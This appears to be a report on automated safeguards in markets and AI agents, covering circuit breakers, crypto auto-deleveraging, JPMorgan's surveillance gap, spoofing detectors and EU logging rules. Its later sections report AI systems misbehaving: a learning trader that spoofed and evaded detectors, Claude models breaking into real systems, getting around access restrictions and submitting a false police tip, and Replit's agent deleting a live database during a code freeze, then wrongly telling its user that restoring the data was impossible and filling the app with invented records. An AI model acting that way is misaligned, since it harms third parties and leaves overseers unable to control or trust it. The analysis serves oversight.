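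In Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward, which can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, describes a similar effect in a model where some investors borrow to buy shares. These investors cannot reduce their positions during a halt, so they do it beforehand, and volatility rises as the price approaches the threshold.

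Studies of real markets disagree. Cho, Russell and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), examined the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where each stock had daily price limits. They found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit was weak. This fits poorly with the usual account of panicking sellers. Goldstein and Kavajecz, in *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (2004), found that NYSE traders brought trades forward before the market-wide halt of 27 October 1997, but they studied only that episode.

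However, *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange. A Spanish stock that reached its limit went into a short auction and then resumed trading, so traders had little reason to rush to trade before the limit. US experience also suggests that a market-wide breaker does not always pull prices down to its next threshold. The S&P 500 triggered the 7% breaker on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them.

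In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath studied pauses in individual Nasdaq stocks and found that traders behaved differently when they expected one. The pauses helped the market find a new price, but afterwards volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

These results may differ because the effect is stronger when a halt does traders more harm. A halt could do a lot of harm under China's design, because the second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, compared with six in the US, and reaching it closed the market until the next day. But the breaker was probably not the only cause of the falls. Investors were already worried about China's economy and currency, and shares fell further later in January, when the breaker was no longer in force.

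### Forced closures in crypto markets on 10 October 2025

When crypto prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025, software at several large exchanges closed customers' positions, including profitable ones, instead of pausing trading.

Most of this trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that never expire and let people bet on a cryptocurrency's price without owning it. Traders put up a deposit, called collateral, and can take a position many times larger. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who uses $1,000 of collateral to bet $10,000 that a price will rise. If the coin costs $100, this is a bet on 100 coins, and a fall to $90 uses up the collateral. The exchange tries to liquidate, or close, the position earlier, at about $91. The sale can push the price down further and cause other traders' positions to be liquidated.

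If the price drops so fast that the exchange can only sell at $88, the trader has lost $1,200, or $200 more than the collateral. An insurance fund normally pays the difference. When the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the winning positions of traders who bet on a fall. The exchange settles these positions at $90, the price at which the loser's collateral ran out, although the market price is $88. A trader who had shorted 100 coins at $100 would make $1,000 instead of $1,200, and the difference covers the missing $200.

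On Hyperliquid, an exchange whose records are public, the software closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging repeatedly, although it is meant to be a last resort. Chitra counts more than 40 uses, while *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) counts roughly 16 rounds, defining a round as an unbroken series of trades.

Both papers estimate that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses. Some excess is hard to avoid because the exchange has to decide how much to take before it knows its selling price. In the example, an exchange that expected to sell at $85 would prepare for a shortfall of $500 instead of $200. The best method that Chitra and colleagues tested on the same data reduced the excess to about $3 million, but their test could not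 show how prices and traders would have reacted to a different method. Hyperliquid's results are still much easier to check than those of Binance, a larger exchange that does not publish enough data for outsiders to reconstruct each decision.

These estimates cover only the profits that traders lost when the exchange closed their positions. A hedged trader can suffer a second loss. Suppose a trader owns $100,000 of a cryptocurrency and has bet $100,000 on a fall in its price. After a 20% fall, the coins have lost $20,000 and the bet has gained about as much. The exchange then closes the bet because it is profitable, which leaves the trader unprotected against further falls. If the coins lose another $10,000, the trader bears the whole loss.

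Nobody has a reliable total for such losses. The other half of a hedge may be on a different exchange or in a private wallet, so one exchange's records don't show which of its winning traders were hedged, and its software can't take those hedges into account. Exchanges with well over 95% of the market by volume choose whose positions to close first by multiplying each trader's profit by the size of the position relative to collateral. Chitra reports that in most past episodes, highly profitable traders who had taken less risk complained that exchanges had closed their positions.

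Hedges within a single exchange can also break. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) distinguishes accounts with separate collateral for each position from those that share it across positions. With shared collateral, a profitable bet on one coin can support a losing bet on another. If the exchange closes the profitable bet, further losses on the other can use up the remaining collateral and lead to another liquidation.

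By late November 2025, the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still nearly 50% lower than before the event, and some commentators blamed its aggressive use of auto-deleveraging. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because Binance had recovered by then even though Chitra's comparison suggests that Binance had overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid.

A trading halt would have protected hedges from forced closure, but halts have their own risks. Chitra and colleagues argue that if a crypto exchange delayed deciding who bears the losses, customers might rush to withdraw their money before the decision. This would be a magnet effect on withdrawals instead of trades. The exchange could also block withdrawals, but then customers couldn't use that money as collateral on other exchanges, which would continue liquidating their positions.

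## JPMorgan's surveillance gap and the search for manipulation

Order limits and circuit breakers respond to quantities that software can measure immediately, such as a price or the size of an order. A manipulator can stay within all these limits, so banks, brokers and exchanges also run surveillance software, which searches order and trade records for suspicious patterns and raises alerts for people to investigate. In 2024 three US regulators penalised JPMorgan, the biggest US bank, because billions of orders had never reached its surveillance software. For about seven years, the software had received less than 1% of order messages on one exchange.

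### From data feed to referral

A typical system works in five steps:

1. Data feeds deliver orders, changes, cancellations and trades, either from the firm's own trading systems or directly from an exchange.
2. The software groups the records by trader and product, so that it can examine a sequence of actions together.
3. It compares each sequence with known patterns of misconduct, called scenarios. Each scenario has adjustable thresholds, called parameters.
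4. If a sequence matches, the software raises an alert. An analyst looks at the trading and either closes the alert or passes it on.
5. Investigators read the trader's messages and ask for an explanation. The firm refers serious cases to a regulator.

A simple scenario for spoofing might flag a trader who bids for at least 20 times as many shares as they sell, and who cancels 90% of those bids within five seconds of the sale. This would catch the trader in the earlier example who bid for 10,000 shares to sell 100, but miss a trader who waited six seconds before cancelling. Extending the limit to ten seconds would catch that trader, but it would also flag more honest traders.

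### Why cancelled orders do not prove intent

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) explains that under US law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it when placing it.

Honest traders can leave almost the same records as spoofers. Suppose a market maker bids for 5,000 shares at $9.99 and offers 200 at $10.04. Someone buys the 200. The market maker takes this as a sign that the price is about to rise, cancels the bid and enters a higher one. The records show a small sale followed at once by the cancellation of a much larger buy order, as they would for a spoofer. But the market maker was willing to buy the 5,000 shares.

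One such sequence proves very little, so investigators look for the same pattern on many days and for evidence of its purpose in messages or program code, such as Sarao's emails asking for a "cancel if close" function.

Even a correct description of the method may not be enough to tell whether it is illegal. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) model spoofing alongside "pinging", in which a trader sends small orders to check for larger hidden ones. They treat both as forms of the same basic manipulation but note that their legal status differs.

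### Training a spoofing detector

A firm can train a model on examples instead of choosing thresholds by hand. Public market data is of little use for this because it doesn't show which orders came from the same trader. Byrd used a simulated market with 1,010 ordinary trading programs. Ten of them predicted short-term price changes from the balance of buy and sell orders, which made them vulnerable to spoofing.

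Byrd then added a program that spoofed deliberately. It bought shares, placed misleading bids to push up the price, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd cut every program's activity into sequences of 20 actions. Of the 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% came from the spoofer.

The order of the actions matters. A trader who buys shares, places three bids, sells the shares and then cancels the bids may be spoofing. The same eight actions in a different order, such as selling before placing most of the bids, may rule out spoofing.

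Byrd chose a neural network as the detector, and it used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. In a test on about 522,000 unseen sequences, it missed one of roughly 16,900 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 others. A simpler network with the same data missed six and wrongly flagged 125, so the main benefit of the better design was fewer false alarms. A detector that used only order size missed 92% of the spoofing.

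Real surveillance is much harder than this test. The training and test sequences came from versions of the same spoofing program, and Byrd knew which program had produced each one. A bank can't be that certain which trading is manipulative. Its confirmed examples are mostly cases that have already been caught, so a detector trained on them may miss methods that have never led to a case.

Earlier research summarised by Byrd suggests that the data matters at least as much as the model. A neural network that had data only on completed trades could detect a "pump and dump", in which a trader pushes up a price and then sells, but not spoofing. Researchers could identify likely spoofing with an expert-designed decision tree when they had a Brazilian broker's private records, which included a consistent code for each trader.

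### Ten million events a day

The amount of work a detector creates depends on its false alerts as well as its detection rate. Suppose a firm's detector examines 10 million events a day, of which 100 are improper. If it catches 90% of the improper events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If a reviewer can check 50 alerts a day, the firm needs 202 reviewers, and each will find a real case roughly every other day.

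The share of alerts that are true is:

**true share = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)**

Here b is the share of events that are improper, h is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the share of proper events it flags. In the example b is only 0.001%, so false alerts far outnumber true ones. The table shows how the result changes with a better detector.

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | True share | Reviewers |
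|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 202 |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 202 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 22 |
| Error rates from Byrd's simulation | 100 | 712 | 12% | 17 |

Byrd's detector wrongly flagged only 0.007% of honest sequences, and 99.8% of its alerts in the simulation were correct. But about one sequence in 31 was spoofing in the simulation. When only one event in 100,000 is spoofing, as here, the same error rate would produce about seven false alerts for every true one. A buyer of surveillance software therefore needs to know how common misconduct was in the supplier's test data.

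A firm can reduce the workload with a second automatic check. If this check dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, 81 true and 500 false alerts would remain. Twelve reviewers could handle them, but 19 of the 100 improper events would go undetected instead of 10. Grouping alerts by trader would also help, since one busy market maker may cause hundreds of false alerts that an analyst can explain together.

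Companies with many AI agents could face similar numbers. At the average pace Zhu and colleagues measured, about 8,300 coding agents would make 10 million tool calls in eight hours.

### Billions of orders outside JPMorgan's surveillance

The arithmetic assumes that the detector receives every event, but JPMorgan's did not, according to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024). Around 2014, the bank began using an outside supplier's software to monitor futures trading but failed to configure some of the data feeds properly, so many orders never entered the system.

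Staff discovered the problem in June 2021 while connecting the bank to a new exchange. A worldwide review then found gaps on at least 30 trading venues. Most of the missing orders were on one US futures exchange, which the CFTC does not name, and on some foreign exchanges open to US customers. On the US exchange, the software failed to receive billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, or more than 99% of the total.

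JPMorgan said these messages came largely from three algorithmic trading firms with "sponsored access", which lets customers send orders to an exchange under a broker's membership. The gap therefore covered fast automated trading, the kind people are least able to monitor without software. The bank told the CFTC that it had closed all the gaps by 2023.

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing and manipulation in precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. In the settlement it described improvements to its surveillance, including coverage of more than 40 futures and options exchanges and three main types of alert for spoofing. JPMorgan says it did not yet know about the missing data. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, Johnson (2024) wrote that these "enhancements" had failed.

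The three regulators were the CFTC, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The amounts below come from their announcements (Federal Reserve, 2024; OCC, 2024; CFTC, 2024).

| Regulator | Announced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 14 March 2024 | $98.2 million |
| OCC | 14 March 2024 | $250 million |
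| CFTC | 23 May 2024 | $200 million, less $100 million for payments to the other two |

After that credit, the total was about $448 million. JPMorgan admitted the CFTC's account of the size and causes of the gaps, but neither admitted nor denied the findings in the OCC's *Consent Order*.

None of the three regulators announced finding manipulation among the missing orders. In February 2024, JPMorgan said its own nearly complete review had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market, according to Banking Dive. This is somewhat reassuring, but the bank stood to benefit from that finding, and the OCC and CFTC both later required further reviews.

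Both banking regulators have since lifted their orders. The Federal Reserve announced in December 2025 that it had ended its order, according to *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan* (Price, 2025). The OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026, explaining only that the bank's safety and compliance no longer required the order (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2026).

### Checking what the monitor receives

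JPMorgan had a quarterly process for comparing some of the data in its surveillance systems with other records. The process left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because staff assumed that these were a "golden source" and needed no testing. The exchanges' records may well have been accurate, but the fault was in the connection between the exchange and the surveillance software, so accurate records did not guarantee that the software received all the data.

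A missing feed is hard to notice because it produces no alerts, and an absence of alerts can look like good conduct. If manipulation is spread evenly across orders, the share a firm detects is roughly the share of orders it receives multiplied by its detector's success rate. A firm that receives 1% of orders and has a 90% success rate catches 0.9% of the manipulation. Raising the success rate to 99% would increase the share caught to only 0.99%, while repairing the feed would increase it to 90%.

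A simple count would have exposed a gap this large. Suppose an exchange's records show that a bank's customers sent 50 million messages in a day, while the bank's surveillance system contains 400,000. Someone who knew nothing about spoofing could see that something was wrong. Even JPMorgan's quarterly comparison could have found the fault within about three months, instead of seven years, if it had covered these feeds. The two counts must come from separate sources, because they would agree if both came from the faulty feed.

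Counting messages does not help with a venue that is missing from the list of feeds to check. The OCC found that JPMorgan lacked adequate governance over the venues where it traded, and required it to:

- keep a complete inventory of trading venues and assess which ones need surveillance
- keep an auditable record of how it had configured each venue's data, including earlier versions
- compare order and trade data automatically where possible
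- check whether a change to one system would affect others that send it data or receive data from it.

The OCC also barred the bank from joining new venues without the agency's approval. These requirements are sensible, but complete data can still be unusable. If a feed delivered every order without the code identifying each trader, the order counts would match but the software could not group the orders by trader. A firm could test for this by sending an artificial spoofing sequence through the whole system and checking that an alert reaches an analyst.

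Relying on an outside supplier did not reduce JPMorgan's responsibility. Johnson warned that connecting different companies' software increases the risk that the systems will not work together, and that even compliance programs with advanced AI may fail. A company that buys a tool to monitor its AI agents would face the same risk with any agent that nobody had connected to the tool.

### A trading program that learned to spoof

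Surveillance teams may also have to deal with programs that manipulate the market even though nobody designed them to. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) discusses this risk using several earlier simulations, including a second experiment from Byrd's 2022 paper.

In that experiment Byrd replaced the deliberate spoofer with a program that used reinforcement learning, meaning it tried different actions and gradually favoured those that earned more reward. The reward was trading profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange, and no part of it encouraged spoofing. The program could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, sell, cancel its orders, renew its bids or do nothing.

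The table compares this program with several others. The detector score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the trading looks more like spoofing. The last column covers traders that relied on the balance of buy and sell orders.

| Program | Mean daily profit | Detector score | Order-book traders' mean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by Byrd | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Spoofing rules written by Byrd | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
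| Learning, but able only to buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learning, with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| The same, with rewards reduced for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| The same, with suspicious actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

With all six actions available, the program learned to spoof and earned more than Byrd's own spoofing rules did. It could have profited from honest trading, but spoofing earned over 100 times as much.

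For the last two rows, Byrd used the detector to guide the program. One version multiplied the profit from each successful trade by one minus the detector score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. The other version used the change in score that each possible action would cause to make suspicious actions less likely. Both versions reduced the score by about 90% or more.

Byrd concludes that the guided programs remained profitable without learning to spoof, but the size of the profits gives some reason for doubt. The guided programs earned about 40 times as much as the honest rules, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much as they did against those rules. These are the traders whom spoofing harms, so the programs may have found ways to mislead them that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises.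 A second detector, trained separately and kept out of the learning process, would have been a stronger test.

Evasion is a realistic concern. Kurshan and colleagues describe another simulation in which a program learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. The researchers trained a detector against it, and eventually the program could avoid detection only by making markets without manipulation. This result is encouraging, but it depends on a detector that keeps adapting.

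Several programs could also divide the work of spoofing, and a detector attached to one program would pick up only part of the pattern. Kurshan and colleagues therefore propose additional detectors that combine order data from across a firm and across the market. They give an example design but did not test it.

### Rules that depend on intent

Byrd points out that under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. An AI agent that learns to spoof without anyone knowing might therefore not break the rule, even if it harms other traders as much as a deliberate spoofer would.

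More detailed records would help only partly. Byrd's program learns to estimate how much each action will earn in each situation. An investigator could use these estimates to explain why the program placed and cancelled bids, but they contain nothing equivalent to Sarao's emails. The people around the program may provide better evidence. A developer who saw a detector score of 0.755 and left the program running would find it harder to call the spoofing inadvertent.

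A duty to supervise avoids much of this problem. The CFTC penalised JPMorgan under Regulation 166.3, which requires firms to supervise their business diligently. A firm can breach this rule without committing any other violation, so the CFTC did not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate the market or that any of the unmonitored orders was improper. A regulator could similarly ask whether a firm had tested its AI agent and monitored the agent's orders. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require detectors as part of a good-faith effort to prevent accidental misconduct. Even so, a firm might do everything required and its agent could still harm other traders, with nobody liable for spoofing.

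Agents may also learn to manipulate prices without cancelling orders. Suppose a program buys ten shares one at a time and each purchase raises the price by one cent, from $10.00 to $10.10. It pays $10.045 a share on average. If it can sell all ten at once for more than that average, it profits from its own effect on the price. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market where this can work because one large order moves the price much less than several small ones. The program in the simulation wasn't told how prices responded to trades, but it found profitable strategies from limited data at moderate levels of volatility. It found none at high volatility. A spoofing detector would have no reason to flag such a program, because every order leads to a trade.

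Rules that define collusion as an agreement raise a similar difficulty. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs learned to respond weakly to new information, which kept their profits above the competitive level. The programs had no agreement and did not communicate, so investigators would find no messages between them.

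## Two incidents with AI agents on live systems

In July 2026 an AI agent run by Anthropic sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to find the tip in its logs. A year earlier, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing. In both cases a simple automatic check could have prevented the action.

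### Anthropic's search through its test records

Anthropic keeps a transcript of what the model wrote and did in each test run. In July 2026 it began reviewing old transcripts, starting with cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

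In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. JPMorgan's surveillance had a similar gap. In all four cases, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

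Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. One person reviewing 50 a day, the pace assumed earlier for surveillance alerts, would need about 800 working years. Anthropic instead used Claude, which found the same four cases and no others that were as serious, though this result depends on how well Claude can judge the conduct of Claude models.

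Milder cases followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on the tool that fetches web pages.

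Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and calls their real-world impact minimal. The report describes examples, so it doesn't show how often such actions occur.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a message from an imaginary witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*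 (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and shut down the test the same day. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts that the company's review had left tests it considered lower-risk until last. The police say they heard about the tip only on 7 October, nine days after Anthropic found it. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete".

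The police had a record of the tip throughout, but their system had marked the notification email as spam, and nobody had read it or passed it to investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Officers found the tip after meeting Anthropic on 8 October, once they knew what to look for. Only Anthropic's evidence showed that the tip came from a language model.

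The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It saw no sign of a breach of its systems, but said this did not make the false information less serious. The nine-day wait after discovery is especially hard to justify. Anthropic may have wanted to be sure of the facts before contacting the police, but a short warning that the tip was false would have taken little effort, and a detective might have acted on the tip in the meantime.

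Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it should stop. This fits the fee and link-shortening cases better than the tip, where the model faced no restriction. Anthropic's more specific explanation for the tip is that the model was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be true, but the police received the same message whatever the model intended.

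### Instructions and action gates

Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so the model had to judge whether a false witness statement counted as destructive.

An action gate could have avoided that judgement by blocking every form submission on an outside website. It would also have stopped some visa applications. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports that Novaknown summarises. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. If someone had noticed the first by the end of July, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

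Such a gate would also block some harmless tasks, because many websites use forms for searches. Anthropic could have allowed forms only on approved sites, or run the test on copies of web pages that were not connected to the originals.

Clearer instructions would probably have helped less. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. The instruction was clear, but to follow it Claude had to identify which click was final. A gate that checked for outgoing form data would not have depended on Claude identifying the final click.

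By the end of August, Anthropic had a gate for a different problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that responds when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The tip came before this gate was in use. Even if the gate had been in place in July, it might have allowed the tip, because internet access was an intended part of that test.

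### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's broadest response was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will keep access off until it has confirmed, by its own judgment, that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The restart depends on a condition rather than a fixed time, much like the "liquidity-based halt" that a trader wanted after August 2015.

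The company also built software to block such actions. When staff tested it on the cases in the report, it blocked all of them. This is weak evidence about future cases, just as the success of Byrd's spoofing detector on a spoofer it had trained on is weak evidence about other spoofers. The test also doesn't show how many legitimate actions the software would block.

Switching off the internet is more reliable because nobody has to predict which action will be harmful. But the suspension applies only to evaluations. It would probably not cover work like that in one of the cases, where a model helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, which could give it a single point of control.

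Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight organisation Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification, Bot Mutiny reports. Outsiders can check the police's record of the tip, but they mostly have to rely on Anthropic's account of the search and the new software.

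### Replit's deleted database

The first-hand accounts of the Replit incident are posts on X from July 2025 by Jason Lemkin, the customer, and Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was using Replit's agent to build an application by describing what he wanted in ordinary language.

About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", an instruction to make no further changes, but nothing in the software enforced it. The agent still had permission to run commands on the live database, including commands that erased data.

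When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had run a command without permission and said it had panicked after seeing what looked like an empty database. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause. A language model generates an account of its past behaviour in the same way as any other text, so the account may be wrong even if it sounds frank. A record of the commands and the database's responses would show whether the agent received an empty result before the deletion.

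The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Masad later explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding the database.

Lemkin also complained that the agent had hidden faults in the application by inventing data, including records for 4,000 fictional people. Invented records can delay detection because a database full of plausible entries looks as if it is working. McCallum's rogue traders similarly hid losses with false trades.

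Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Over the following weekend, Replit began to separate the database that developers use for testing from the one that holds live data, a simple check that had been missing. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. Replit also began work on a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without letting it alter anything. Either measure would have protected the live data better than the freeze, which relied on the agent to obey.

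### How long each stage took

The stages below follow the harm formula, with two more for telling the people affected and reconstructing the events.

| Stage | Philadelphia tip | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Unknown, but only one form submission | Seconds, by the agent's own account |
| Detection | 72 days | Unknown |
| Decision and halt | Same day as detection | Too late to halt anything |
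| Telling those affected | 9 or 10 days after detection | The customer asked the agent himself |
| Reconstruction | Up to 10 days | Unknown |

A kill switch would not have undone either action, since each was complete almost at once. In Philadelphia, faster detection could still have limited the harm by letting the police discard the tip sooner and by ending the test, which instead ran for ten more weeks. At Replit, the backup mattered more than detection speed because it allowed an apparently irreversible action to be undone.

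Anthropic had the full transcript of the false tip from the first night, but neither staff nor software examined it until September. At Citigroup, by contrast, alerts came promptly but nobody acted on them. Better records would have changed little for Anthropic without an earlier review. It could have scanned each day's transcripts for submitted forms, which is much easier than searching for bad behaviour in general.

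Anthropic took even longer to find the January break-in, about seven months. These delays don't show how long detection typically takes, because both cases surfaced in a search of old records, which finds errors that nobody noticed at the time. Errors that someone corrected within a minute are less likely to become public, and undiscovered errors have no detection time to include.

### How often agents do this

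Two published incidents cannot show how common such errors are. Lemkin had a large audience and chose to post about his experience, while Anthropic chose what to search and what to disclose. Other companies make similar choices, so a company that publishes more cases may simply have searched harder. According to a report by The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises, Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had entered three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026 until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September.

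Calculating a rate also requires the number of occasions on which an agent could have made the error. Several counts from 2026 include such a number, but the resulting rates differ widely.

| Count | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government test of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

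The first row comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The 21% therefore describes one difficult test under permissive conditions. With so few runs, the underlying rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11% to 35%.

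The other two rows count only break-ins, a narrower category than the institute's "unsanctioned actions". The wider search also included many transcripts from runs in which the model probably couldn't reach an outside system. Including these runs makes the rate look tiny, but they provide little evidence about an agent that does have access. The fairest denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent had live access to something it could damage.

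Anthropic has also monitored Claude Mythos Preview for a wider range of behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's assessment of the model, lists attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model) and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates include only behaviour that the monitoring detected.

Even a rate that low can produce many cases. If each completion led to one tool call, the 8,300 coding agents in the earlier example would generate 10 million completions in eight hours. They could get around restrictions almost 1,000 times without exceeding 0.01%. The count doesn't show how many would cause harm, and none of these figures measures how often customers' agents delete data or submit false information.

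## The EU logging duty and the design of an agent audit trail

Anthropic could trace the false murder tip to its model because it had kept a transcript of the test run. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk. For nearly all of these systems, the Act does not specify what a log must contain, so organisations that run agents will have to design much of the audit trail themselves.

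### Logs under the AI Act

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, point out that algorithmic trading is not listed, so the logging duty may not apply directly to a trading agent. General coding isn't listed either, so the duty probably would not have applied to Replit's agent.

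Three articles deal with logs. Their wording appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring the system in use.
- Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
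- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the false tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days, but not for the January break-in, which it found after about seven months. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. The Act requires companies to keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but leaves each company to judge whether it does.

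The phrase "under their control" creates another gap. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, but someone who runs an agent on a home computer may hold the only log. The paper treats this user as provider, deployer and overseer at once. However, the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so perhaps nobody would have to keep that log.

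*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that Article 21(2) requires providers to give authorities access to their logs on a reasoned request. A 2026 EU amendment gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the EU body that centrally supervises certain AI systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office may inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data. Such an order can preserve logs beyond their six-month retention period, but only if the AI Office issues it in time.

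### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk system | Logging rules apply |
|---|---|
| Serves a use listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Belongs to a regulated product under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
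| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duty until it makes a significant change to the design. Developers often replace the model behind an agent, so the duty could soon apply if authorities count a new model as a significant change.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company is presumed to comply with a rule if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since completed one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

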